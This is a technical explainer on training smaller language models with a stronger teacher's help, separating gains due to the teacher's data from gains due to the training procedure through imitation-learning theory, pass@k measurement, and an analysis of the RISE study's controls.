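# Training weaker models on a stronger model's outputs: separating gains from the data and gains from the training procedure

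## The kinds of help a stronger model can give, and how gains are measured

Distillation means training one AI model with the help of another, usually stronger, model. In research on language models, the stronger model is called the teacher and the model in training is called the student. Developers use distillation to give small, cheap models some of the abilities of large ones. In *Lecture 7* of a course on how developers refine language models, Lambert notes that the word has two meanings. Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and in the technical sense of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's full set of probabilities for the next token. In everyday use, distillation covers any training of a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs.

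Students often improve when trained with a stronger model's help, but it is hard to say why. Suppose a small model solves 30% of a set of mathematics problems, and 45% after a training run in which a large model rewrote its failed solutions. The large model's solutions may have contained methods that the student lacked. Or the gain may come from the training procedure, which included several rounds of practice and used the student's own mistakes, and competent solutions from any source would have worked as well. Or neither the solutions nor the procedure may have helped much without the other. The two accuracy figures are consistent with all three explanations, and a developer deciding whether to pay for a teacher or for a complicated training procedure needs to know which is correct.

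### What the teacher supplies

A demonstration is a complete worked response that the student learns to reproduce. It depends less on the student than any other form of help, because the teacher writes it from the problem alone. A developer can therefore generate demonstrations once and train many students on them. The drawback is that the student only practises continuing text written by the teacher. If the student later makes an early mistake of its own, it has to continue from a position that no demonstration contained.

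Teachers also make mistakes, so developers often run demonstrations through an answer checker and discard the failures. In mathematics, the checker compares the final answer with a known one. In programming, it runs tests on the code. The filtered demonstrations therefore carry information from the known answers or tests as well as from the teacher.

A correction starts from something the student wrote. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained models to fix software bugs. The student began a repair and the teacher took over at a random step. The researchers kept only the runs whose repair passed the tests, and trained the student on the teacher's part alone. In one example, the student spent 29 turns failing to locate the bug before the teacher took over and fixed it. The idea comes from DAgger, a 2011 algorithm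 in which an expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner reaches. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) also mixes student and teacher turns within one task and trains the student on the teacher's actions. A correction can also be a whole new answer. In RISE, a method introduced in *Recursive Introspection* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the student attempts a problem and the teacher then writes a better next attempt.

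In on-policy distillation the student writes the entire response and the teacher only scores each token of it. The usual score is

$$\text{score}(y_t) = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y_t$ is the token that the student wrote at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything the student had written before it, and $\pi_T$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to that token. If the teacher gives a token probability 0.4 and the student gives it 0.1, the score is about +1.4 and training makes the token more likely. With 0.01 from the teacher and 0.2 from the student, the score is about −3.0 and training makes the token less likely. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this version, which scores only the token that the student happened to draw, as the most common one.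 Other versions compare the two models' probabilities for many candidate tokens at each position. All of them need access to the teacher's probabilities, and normally a teacher that divides text into the same tokens as the student. Demonstrations require neither.

Text is on-policy if the current student produced it, and off-policy if it comes from anywhere else, including an older version of the same student. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, distinguish off-policy from "offline", which means only that the developers fixed the text before training began. They also treat where the text comes from and what the teacher contributes as separate choices. A teacher can supply full next-token probabilities for text that either it or the student wrote, and the same loss function applies at each position in both cases.

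### Four ways to train

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of given responses, token by token. For a problem $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the student's adjustable weights, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the response before it. A token to which the student gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so training pushes hardest on the tokens the student was least likely to write. Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* that the sum normally covers only the response; the problem serves as context, and the student does not learn to produce it. The formula does not account for correctness, so SFT on a wrong solution makes that solution more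 likely. The result therefore depends heavily on how the developers choose the responses.

Rejection sampling means generating several responses to each problem and keeping only those whose final answer is correct. Lambert describes a more general form, which consists of choosing problems, generating responses, scoring them, and fine-tuning on the best ones with the ordinary SFT loss. In this form, a learned scoring model can replace the answer checker. (Without the fine-tuning, the procedure is best-of-N sampling, which picks a good answer at the time of use and leaves the model unchanged.) The filter also changes the mix of problems, because a problem with no correct responses drops out of the training set, while an easy one can contribute many examples. A response with a correct result can still be a bad training example. Lauffer and colleagues found that training on some runs that passed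 every test badly degraded the student, because those runs contained long loops of nearly identical file-reading commands.

Self-training is training a model on its own selected responses, with no stronger model involved. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) ran a typical version in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*. They sampled 256 responses to each training problem from the model, kept up to eight that a checker marked correct, and trained the model on those with SFT. The model had written all of this training text itself, so the checker's verdicts were the only outside information. Some versions don't use a checker. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) treated the model's most frequent answer to a problem as correct in one arm of their experiments.

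Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also uses the student's own responses and an answer checker, but the student learns from incorrect responses as well as correct ones. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 5*, a model has to add up all the primes below 20. A program extracts the final answer, and the response earns a reward of 1 if that answer is 77. In GRPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm, the student writes a group of responses to each problem, and the update makes the correct ones more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, whereas self-training would discard the incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues point out that if every response in the group is wrong, the problem has no effect on the update.

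### The word "oracle"

Papers in this area use "oracle" to mean both the teacher and the answer checker, sometimes in the same table. Qu and colleagues use "SFT on oracle data" for training on a more capable model's responses, and "with oracle" for a test in which the student may consult an answer checker after each attempt. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) uses oracle supervision to mean known solutions and an exact-match test. *CoEvo* (2026) uses the term for a deterministic rule-checking program, and its method has no teacher model.

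Confusing oracle supervision with help from a stronger model can lead a reader to misjudge where a gain came from. Qi and colleagues used oracle supervision to raise the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, from 31.0% to 53.3% on a set of logic puzzles. The model learned from its own responses and an answer key, but a reader who took the oracle for a stronger model would credit the 22-point gain to a teacher.

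### Three outcomes

Studies of distillation tend to report that a student "got better at reasoning", which can mean at least three different things. One is pass@1, the chance of solving a problem in a single attempt. Another is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ on each independent attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k,$$

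because $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that all $k$ attempts fail. The score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. Kim and colleagues call the average pass@1 "accuracy" and the average pass@k "capability", and they give a small example in which the two rank a pair of models in opposite orders.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, success rate | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Problem 2, success rate | 0.9 | 0.5 |
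| Problem 3, success rate | 0.003 | 0.5 |
| Average pass@1 | 0.601 | 0.5 |
| Average pass@256 | 0.845 | 1.0 |

With 256 attempts, both models are practically certain to solve the first two problems. On the third, the first model's chance is $1 - 0.997^{256}$, or about 0.537, so its average is 0.845, while the second model's chance is indistinguishable from 1. The order changes even with two attempts, where the first model averages 0.662 and the second 0.75. Training can therefore raise pass@1 by making a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, and lower pass@k by making rare successes rarer. Kim and colleagues found that RLVR raised accuracy in their models without raising pass@256.

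Nobody observes $p$ directly, so researchers estimate pass@k from samples. If $c$ of $n$ responses are correct, the standard estimate, which Lambert gives, is

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

the share of all possible sets of $k$ responses that contain at least one correct one. With one correct response in ten, pass@5 comes out at 0.5. Zero correct responses do not prove that a problem is beyond the model. As Xu and colleagues work out, no success in 128 attempts shows only, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 2.3%.

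When a study counts the problems that a student has "newly" learned to solve, it may include some solved by luck. Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B twice on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 128 attempts at each problem. In the second test, the model solved 7 of the 25 problems it had never solved in the first, each exactly once. It had not been trained in between, so all seven were due to luck. A study that counts new successes therefore needs to run the same tests on an untrained copy of the student to measure how many would have appeared anyway.

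Self-correction over turns is a model's ability to improve its answer when it tries the same problem again after seeing its earlier attempts. Pass@k does not measure it, since the attempts there are independent. More attempts also mean more chances to be right, and Qu and colleagues use a set of four measures to separate that effect from real correction:

- m1@t1 is the accuracy of one first attempt.
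- m5@t1 takes five separate first attempts and marks the most common answer.
- m1@t5 has the model answer five times in sequence, with earlier attempts in view, and again marks the most common answer.
- p1@t5 ends the sequence as soon as an answer checker accepts an answer.

Their figures for Mistral-7B, a small open model, before any RISE training show why the distinction is needed. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the model scored 33.7% on its first attempt (m1@t1) and 39.0% with a vote over five connected attempts (m1@t5), a gain of about five points. A vote over five independent attempts (m5@t1) scored 49.4%, about three times the gain, so the improvement from connected attempts is not evidence of a special ability to fix errors. The p1@t5 score of 46.9% relies on the checker, so it should be compared with pass@5 rather than with either vote.

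### Two controls

Researchers test whether the training procedure matters by keeping the data fixed and changing the procedure. They take the responses that a teacher wrote for some elaborate method and train a fresh copy of the same student on them with plain SFT. This is called the filtered-output control when they use only the correct responses. Qu and colleagues trained on the teacher's responses from RISE, once with all of them and once with only the correct ones, and neither version gave the student RISE's improvement over turns. If plain SFT matches the elaborate method, the responses were enough and the extra procedure was unnecessary. A shortfall means that the procedure contributed something, but it doesn't show that the teacher was dispensable, because both students learned from the teacher's text.

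Keeping the training procedure fixed and changing the data tests the teacher's contribution. Xu and colleagues put Qwen3-8B through three rounds of SFT on one stream of problems. In one arm the model wrote the solutions itself, and in another gpt-oss-120b, a larger model from OpenAI, wrote them. The same answer key filtered both sets. Xu and colleagues had to match the amount of data deliberately, because their original settings kept 247 examples per round in the teacher's arm and only 50 in a self-training arm, so a difference in results could have come from either the author of the examples or their number. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) makes a similar comparison with plans for repairing workflows. The same checking program filters a teacher's plans in one arm and the student's own in another. RLVR could use that checker too, but it would change the update rule as well as the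 author.

Each control varies either the data or the procedure and holds the other fixed, but the measured effect can depend on which data or procedure is held fixed. Suppose an elaborate procedure gains 10 points with the teacher's text and 2 with the student's own, while plain SFT gains 3 and 1. Replacing plain SFT with the elaborate procedure then adds 7 points with the teacher's text and 1 with the student's. Replacing the student's text with the teacher's adds 8 points under the elaborate procedure and 2 under plain SFT. A study needs all four combinations to discover this, and even then there is no single correct way to divide the 10 points between the data and the procedure.

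## What imitation-learning theory predicts

Imitation learning is the study of how a program can learn a task by copying an expert. Researchers developed most of its theory for robots, vehicles and games, but it applies to language models with few changes. The state is the problem plus the text written so far, an action is the next token, and the horizon $T$ is the number of steps. SFT on demonstrations is what this field calls behavior cloning. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the theory of behavior cloning to analyse training on the teacher's text. The theory gives reasons to expect the training procedure to matter even when the teacher is perfect, but it describes conditions under which the procedure should make no difference.

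### Compounding error

After its first mistake, a student trained only on demonstrations is in unfamiliar territory, where a second mistake is more likely. A low error rate gives little protection over a long task. If a student errs on 0.1% of steps, the chance that it completes 1,000 steps without an error is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37,$$

and for 10,000 steps it is about 1 in 22,000.

How much this matters depends on what follows the first error. If the student could carry on as though nothing had happened, 1,000 steps would contain one mistake on average, and few tasks would suffer. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out the worst case. Let $J$ be the expected total cost of a task in which each step costs between 0 and 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be the student's error rate in the states that the teacher visits. Then

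$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the chance of leaving the teacher's path, which is at most $T\varepsilon$. The other comes from the steps that remain after the student leaves it, since each may incur the full cost. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the extra cost is at most 0.1 over 10 steps and at most 10 over 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps the bound is uninformative because it reaches 1,000, the highest cost possible.

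Some tasks do behave this badly. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which the expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

One task that fits this formula is writing the same one of two symbols over and over. The student copies the last symbol it wrote, but with probability $\varepsilon$ it slips and writes the other one. After a slip, every symbol is wrong until the next slip. With $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, the student gets about 284 of 1,000 symbols wrong. It would get one wrong if it were given the correct previous symbol each time, as in training on demonstrations.

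Compounding error therefore predicts that, as tasks get longer, plain SFT will fall further behind procedures that use the student's own attempts, and that failures will cluster after the student's first mistake. The worst case is probably too pessimistic for language models. Many tokens can continue a solution equally well, so departing from the teacher's wording is often not a mistake. A model that has learned to correct itself can also write that its last step was wrong and redo it.

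### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger as a remedy. It has four steps:

1. The teacher performs the task, and the student trains on its actions.
2. The student performs the task and makes its own mistakes.
3. For every state the student visited, the teacher supplies the action it would have taken there.
4. The student trains on all the labels collected so far, and the cycle returns to step 2.

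The guarantee for the best student produced along the way is

$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + uT\varepsilon' + \text{a constant}.$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards, and $\varepsilon'$ is the lowest error rate that any single student could achieve over all the states collected. With $u = 5$, $T = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon' = 0.001$, the main term is 5, compared with the bound of 1,000 for plain imitation. However, $\varepsilon'$ may be higher than $\varepsilon$, because the student's own states include confusing ones that the teacher never visits.

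The advantage disappears when the student cannot recover from its mistakes. Ross and colleagues point out that $u$ can then be as large as $T$, which makes the bound no better than the one for plain imitation. The guarantee also requires a number of training rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, which is thousands in this example, and a training method whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed student in hindsight. The proof obtains this second property from a strongly convex loss (one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point), but the loss of a neural network does not have that shape.

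The teacher must also give good guidance in states it would never have reached itself. A language model may not do so when continuing a weaker model's muddled solution. *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Torr and Ren, 2026) describes how this can create a feedback loop. An update can bring the student closer to the teacher at one point in the text while making unsuccessful continuations more likely. The student's next attempts then lead to text where the teacher is unreliable, and the student trains on that guidance too.

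A training step towards a better teacher can make the student worse. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) prove this in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* for reverse KL, a measure of mismatch that many on-policy methods minimise. Their argument uses three possible responses with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. Suppose the student gives them probabilities of 5%, 65% and 30%, and the teacher 60%, 1% and 39%. The teacher's average reward is 0.605 and the student's is 0.375. They disagree most about the middle response, so a small idealised training step mostly takes probability away from it. About three quarters of that probability goes to the worst response, because the student already gave it a higher probability than the best one, and the average reward falls. A student that matched the teacher completely would have a higher average reward than it started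 with, but training often stops before that point. Agrawal and colleagues also show that, under their assumptions, minimising cross-entropy on the teacher's choices in the student's states guarantees improvement at each small step.

Several methods for language models borrow from DAgger, including RISE and the expert corrections of Lauffer and colleagues. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, students trained with these corrections scored 14% higher in relative terms than students trained by traditional imitation at 7 billion parameters, and 13% higher at 32 billion. The theory of compounding error predicts a gain on long tasks like these. But the teacher text in the corrections also differed from the text in ordinary demonstrations, so the gain cannot be attributed to the starting states alone.

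### When plain imitation is enough

The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound takes the error rate as given and does not ask how many demonstrations the student needs to reach it. In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra counted demonstrations instead, and the horizon penalty disappeared. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, restate their theorem. Suppose a student minimises the log loss, which is the ordinary SFT loss, on $n$ complete demonstrations. Leaving out constants and a term for the level of confidence,

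$$D(\text{student}, \text{teacher}) \lesssim \frac{\log |\Pi|}{n}.$$

$|\Pi|$ is the number of different models that training could produce. $D$ is the squared Hellinger distance between the teacher's and student's probabilities for whole responses. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two models have no response in common. If the teacher always gives the same response to a problem, the student's expected reward falls short of the teacher's by at most about $R \cdot D$, where $R$ is the highest total reward for a task. If the teacher's responses vary, the shortfall can be about $R\sqrt{D}$. Neither expression contains $T$.

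The older bound and the newer theorem are compatible. Longer demonstrations contain more training examples, so with $n$ demonstrations of $T$ tokens each, the error rate per token falls to roughly $\log|\Pi|/(nT)$. The chance of an error somewhere in the response is up to $T$ times that, or $\log|\Pi|/n$, which cancels one factor of $T$. The other factor came from allowing a loss of up to 1 at each step, so it disappears when the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer. A student that errs on 0.1% of tokens still has only a 37% chance of producing 1,000 tokens without an error, but according to the theorem, with the number of demonstrations fixed, its error rate per token should be inversely proportional to their length.

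Foster and colleagues also showed that, under these conditions, no procedure that consults the teacher during training can do better in the worst case. The conditions are demanding:

- The student must be able to represent the teacher's behaviour exactly.
- The teacher that wrote the demonstrations must also be the standard against which the student is judged.
- The set of possible students must not grow with the length of the task, as it would if each position had its own separate predictor.
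- The total reward must not grow with length either.
- Training must actually find the student with the lowest loss.

Language models satisfy some of these requirements. A single network handles every position, and mathematics problems usually give one reward for the final answer. The requirement that the student can represent the teacher is much less likely to hold when a small model imitates a large one. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) found that when it fails, next-token prediction can again have a penalty proportional to the horizon, and no efficient change to the training loss removes much of that penalty in the worst case. The paper leaves open whether consulting the teacher during training would help. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) argues for this, because a student trained on the states it reaches itself can learn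 to recover from its mistakes.

The comparison also depends on how the teacher's supervision is measured. The theorem counts whole demonstrations, while *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts the states that the teacher labels. By the second measure, a student that chooses which states the teacher labels can provably beat behavior cloning.

For the filtered-output control, the theorem predicts that plain SFT on the teacher's responses will catch up with a more elaborate procedure as the number of responses grows, even on long tasks. A gap that remains with plenty of data suggests that one of the theorem's conditions does not hold. A gap at a single, modest data size is much weaker evidence of this, because modern networks have billions of weights. That makes $\log|\Pi|$ enormous, and the theorem's bound is too loose to be useful for the few thousand examples in a typical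 experiment.

### Teachers that make mistakes

On-policy distillation often beats SFT even when teacher and student share an architecture, so the student's limited capacity cannot be the whole explanation. Sriraman and colleagues propose that the teacher's errors are responsible. They keep the assumption that the student can represent the behaviour it should learn, and change the standard for judging it. Foster and colleagues compared the student with the teacher that wrote the demonstrations. Sriraman and colleagues compare it with an error-free version of that teacher, which the student never sees. At each token, the teacher that it does see follows

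$$\pi_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\pi^* + \eta\,\nu,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the error-free teacher, $\nu$ is a source of noise, and $\eta$ is the chance that the next token comes from the noise.

SFT still teaches the student to match the noisy teacher, with no horizon penalty, but a student that matches the noisy teacher closely can be far from the error-free one. Only a fraction $(1-\eta)^T$ of demonstrations contain no noise, and after the first bad token a demonstration continues from a prefix the error-free teacher would never have produced. On-policy training avoids this because the student generates the text and the teacher only suggests a token at each position, so a bad suggestion at token 50 does not affect the suggestion at token 51.

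Sriraman and colleagues calculate how much the student's distance from the noisy teacher can understate its distance from the error-free one. The factor is about $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$ for fixed demonstrations and $(1-\eta)^{-2}$ for suggestions on the student's own text, provided that the error-free teacher always gives the same response. For 1,000 tokens this gives:

| Noise per token | Demonstrations without noise | Factor, fixed demonstrations | Factor, student's own text |
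|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90% | 1.1 | 1.0002 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 2.7 | 1.002 |
| 1% | 0.004% | about 24,000 | 1.02 |

The number of demonstrations needed grows by the same factor, and in the worst case, provably no method using only fixed demonstrations can avoid the exponential growth. The on-policy algorithm NAIL needs a number of rounds that grows with $T^2$ in general, which is within a factor of $T$ of the best possible. This is what "optimal" means here for on-policy distillation.

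NAIL requires the noise rate and the noise source in advance. A second algorithm does not, and the number of rounds it needs does not depend on length, but it assumes that the error-free teacher has only one right token at each position. It also requires $\eta(1+\rho) < 1$, where $\rho$ is the largest share of the noise that can fall on any one token. The right token then has a probability of at least $1-\eta$ and no wrong token has more than $\eta\rho$, so the right token is the teacher's most likely token. Scattered slips meet this condition easily. If a misconception always produces the same wrong token, $\rho$ is 1, and the method works only if the misconception appears less than half the time. Real teachers have misconceptions as well as slips, and sampling from such a teacher again will not correct the misconceptions.

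The experiments support the theory but also limit how far it applies to current practice. In one experiment, small networks learned to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate steps. With an almost perfect teacher, most methods worked and SFT learned fastest. The researchers then corrupted 20% of the teacher's tokens and made its output noise after the first error. NAIL students reached perfect accuracy. SFT students learned nothing, and neither did students trained with standard on-policy distillation, even after more than a million interactions with the teacher. The main difference between the practical version of NAIL and standard on-policy distillation is that the NAIL student always writes its most likely token during training instead of sampling at random. Random sampling adds errors to the text, and this teacher was useless after any error.

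In the other experiment, a 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 model learned school mathematics from a 1-billion-parameter one that solved about 60% of GSM8K. All the on-policy methods clearly beat SFT. Because the student was much smaller than its teacher, either capacity or noise could explain the result. When the researchers raised the teacher's sampling randomness until its accuracy fell to 0%, only one version of NAIL still taught the student anything.

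*Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) reports a related result without artificial noise. On-policy distillation from a teacher with additional training worked even on problems the teacher always failed, so a teacher's token-by-token signal can be useful even when its final answers are wrong. But distillation from a teacher trained by the same recipe as the student was ineffective even on problems the teacher always solved, which a theory about error rates does not explain.

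The noisy-teacher result does not apply directly to the filtered-output control, because the SFT student in that result trains on every demonstration, good or bad, without an answer checker. With a checker, a developer can discard most of the bad responses before training. The teacher must then generate extra responses, but the number is modest for a teacher that solves 60% of problems, which needs fewer than two responses on average for each correct one. If teacher noise is the main reason plain SFT falls behind, filtering should close much of the gap. It will not close all of it, because a response can contain errors and still end in the right answer.

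### Self-training as sharpening

Self-training has no teacher, so any gain has to come from the model itself, the answer checker, or both. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, analyse the case without a checker. A model that trains on its own text cannot gain new information about the world, but it can make better use of what it has, because recognising a good response is often easier than producing one. In the process they call sharpening, the model scores its own responses, and training concentrates its probability on the highest-scoring ones.

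In the simplest version, the score is the probability the model assigns to the whole response. Picking the most likely token at each step does not always find the most likely response. Suppose a model starts with token A 60% of the time and then chooses evenly among ten endings, so each full response has a probability of 6%. It starts with token B the other 40% of the time and then gives the same ending 90% of the time, so that response has a probability of 36%. Choosing token by token leads to A and a 6% response. Sampling many responses and keeping the most likely one finds the 36% response, and training on it makes the model give that response on the first attempt.

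How hard this is depends on coverage, the average over problems of $1/p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for its own favourite response. If $p$ is 0.5 on half the problems and 0.001 on the rest, coverage is 501. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to coverage, and that SFT on the best of many samples needs close to this minimum. Reinforcement learning that explores unusual responses sometimes needs fewer samples, but only if the set of possible models has a helpful structure and the favourite response is clearly ahead of the runner-up.

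They tested the SFT version by drawing 50 responses to each problem and training on the most likely one. Accuracy for Phi3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, rose by 19% on MATH, a set of competition problems, 12% on a logic benchmark and 2% on GSM8K, relative to the original model choosing its most likely token at each step. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each training run, so they are somewhat inflated. Picking responses by likelihood without training sometimes lowered accuracy. Llama3.2-3B was too weak at some tasks for its likelihoods to be a useful guide, and GPT-3.5 on GSM8K gave higher likelihood to short responses that skipped the reasoning.

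Sharpening should raise pass@1 and leave pass@k for large $k$ unchanged or lower. It should also reduce accuracy wherever the model's most common answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, training on its most common answer drives its accuracy on that problem towards zero. An answer checker would keep only the right answers, so self-training with a checker can make the right answer the most common one.

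A checker can only choose among responses the student has written. If the student solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 256 samples contain a correct solution only about 23% of the time. A teacher that can solve the problem provides a solution in a few attempts, and that solution may use a method the student would almost never try.

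## Keeping the teacher's answers and changing the training: the RISE control

RISE trains a student on better answers to problems it has just failed. Those answers can come from a teacher or from the student's own best attempts, so comparing the two can measure what the teacher adds. Qu and colleagues also used the filtered-output control to measure what the training procedure adds. The control did much worse than RISE over several attempts, but it differed from RISE in several ways, so the result alone does not show which differences mattered.

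### How RISE works

RISE turns each problem into a conversation. The student answers, receives a fixed message that the answer is incorrect, and tries again with the earlier exchange in its context.

A round of training begins with the student attempting every problem in the training set (7,473 problems for GSM8K and 7,500 for MATH). It gets one attempt at each problem in the first round and up to two in the second. If all its attempts fail, the researchers look for a better answer in one of two ways:

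- In the teacher version, a more capable model such as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 reads the conversation and writes five answers. The researchers keep a correct one if there is one, and otherwise a wrong one.
- In the self-generated version, the student writes 16 more answers and the researchers choose among those.

Both versions rely on the answer key. GPT-3.5 solved only 66.4% of the GSM8K test problems on its first attempt, so choosing the best of five answers makes it a considerably better teacher.

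The student then trains on the conversations with a weighted form of the SFT loss. Training maximises the average of

$$\sum_{t} e^{r_t/\tau}\,\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t),$$

where $y_t$ is the answer at turn $t$, $s_t$ is the problem and everything that came before that answer, $r_t$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\tau$ controls how much more a correct answer counts than a wrong one. With $\tau = 1$, a correct answer has a weight of about 2.72 and a wrong one a weight of 1. Qu and colleagues found that these weights favoured easy problems, where the student was often right already, so they subtracted the average weight for each problem. If a problem has one correct and one wrong answer, the weights become about +0.86 and −0.86. If all its answers are correct, they become zero.

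After each round, RISE went back to the original model and trained it on the data from all rounds so far, which worked better than continuing to train the latest version. Because resources were limited, RISE ran only two rounds with a teacher and one with self-generated answers.

Llama2-7B needed preparation before RISE, because models of its size often ignored the required format and the instruction to revise. The researchers first ran ordinary SFT on multi-turn conversations written by a more capable model, a stage they call "knowledge boosting". This stage was meant to teach style and instruction-following, but it also raised the student's first-attempt accuracy on GSM8K from 10.5% to 32.9%. Two rounds of RISE then added only 4.4 points. Many of the original model's failures may therefore have had more to do with following the format than with mathematics. The study used models and benchmarks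 from 2024, and a student that already follows instructions well would probably gain less from this stage.

### Plain SFT on the same answers

In the control, Llama2-7B was trained with plain SFT on the teacher's answers from RISE, either all of them or only the correct ones. Each answer now came after its problem with no failed attempt in between.

The test compares a vote over five independent attempts with a vote over five connected ones. In the connected attempts, the student receives the same message after every answer, saying that the answer was incorrect even if it was right, so the message doesn't reveal which answers were wrong. All figures are percentages of test problems that Llama2-7B solved.

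| Training | GSM8K, first attempt | GSM8K, five independent | GSM8K, five connected | MATH, first attempt | MATH, five independent | MATH, five connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 | 22.8 | 11.1 | 1.9 | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| Boost only | 32.9 | 45.4 | 39.2 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| SFT on all teacher answers | 25.7 | 41.8 | 31.2 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| SFT on correct teacher answers | 27.4 | 42.2 | 34.0 | 5.8 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
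| RISE, one round | 35.6 | 49.7 | 50.7 | 6.3 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| RISE, two rounds | 37.3 | 51.0 | 55.0 | 5.8 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

Plain SFT on the correct answers raised first-attempt accuracy on GSM8K by 16.9 points, 63% of the full method's 26.8-point gain. On MATH, it matched two rounds of RISE, with both students solving 5.8% of the problems on the first attempt. A developer who needs only a single good answer would get most of the benefit from the teacher's text and an ordinary training run.

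After two rounds of RISE, five connected attempts on GSM8K beat five independent ones by 4.0 points, but in the control they trailed by 8.2 points, or about 108 of the 1,319 test problems. Each figure compares a student with itself, so the control's lower starting point does not explain the difference. With connected attempts, RISE leads the control by 21.0 points, of which 9.9 were present on the first attempt and 11.1 came from later attempts.

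The evidence from MATH, a harder benchmark, is weaker. After two rounds of RISE, connected and independent attempts tied at 10.4%, while the control's connected attempts scored 2.4 points below its independent ones. RISE therefore removed the disadvantage of connected attempts but did not give them an advantage.

Qu and colleagues describe the control more negatively than their figures justify. They write that it did not teach self-improvement, "largely preserving or degrading" performance over five turns compared with the first response. That is true on MATH, where accuracy fell from 5.8% to 5.5% with only the correct answers and stayed at 5.0% with all of them. On GSM8K, though, accuracy rose over the five turns by 6.6 points with only the correct answers and 5.5 with all of them, compared with 0.6 for the untrained model. This rise does not show that the control taught the model to correct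 its answers, because voting over five independent attempts raised its accuracy by more, 14.8 points.

The two versions of the control also test the theory that teacher errors hold plain SFT back. Removing the wrong answers added 2.8 points to the control's connected attempts, out of a 23.8-point gap between RISE and SFT on all the answers, so wrong final answers were not the main problem. This is only a weak test, because the choice among five answers had already removed many of the teacher's errors.

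### Do connected attempts really help?

The advantage of connected attempts is the main evidence that RISE teaches correction, so its size matters. In the conference version, Qu and colleagues extend the GSM8K comparison to ten attempts.

| Attempts | Untrained, independent | Untrained, connected | One round, independent | One round, connected | Two rounds, independent | Two rounds, connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
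| 2 | 15.2 | 11.0 | 39.9 | 41.4 | 40.6 | 42.0 |
| 5 | 22.8 | 11.1 | 49.7 | 50.7 | 51.0 | 55.0 |
| 7 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 55.2 | 55.1 | 55.7 | 57.0 |
| 10 | 27.8 | 11.2 | 57.6 | 57.8 | 57.2 | 60.3 |

After one round, the two kinds of attempt are nearly equal. With two to ten attempts, connected attempts range from 0.4 points behind to 2.2 points ahead. After two rounds they are always ahead, by 1.3 to 4.0 points, and the lead is largest at five attempts, the number used in the headline comparison.

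The researchers ran each experiment only once, because of the cost, and reported no error bars. With 1,319 test problems, the choice of problems alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about 1.4 points, and a second training run could differ for other reasons too. A lead of one or two points could easily be luck. The change from the untrained model is much too large to be luck, since that model's connected attempts were 11.7 points behind its independent ones at five attempts and 16.6 behind at ten. RISE clearly made connected attempts about as good as independent ones. The evidence that it made them better is weaker for Llama2-7B, though Mistral-7B, the study's other main student, had a lead of 8.6 points after one round with a teacher.

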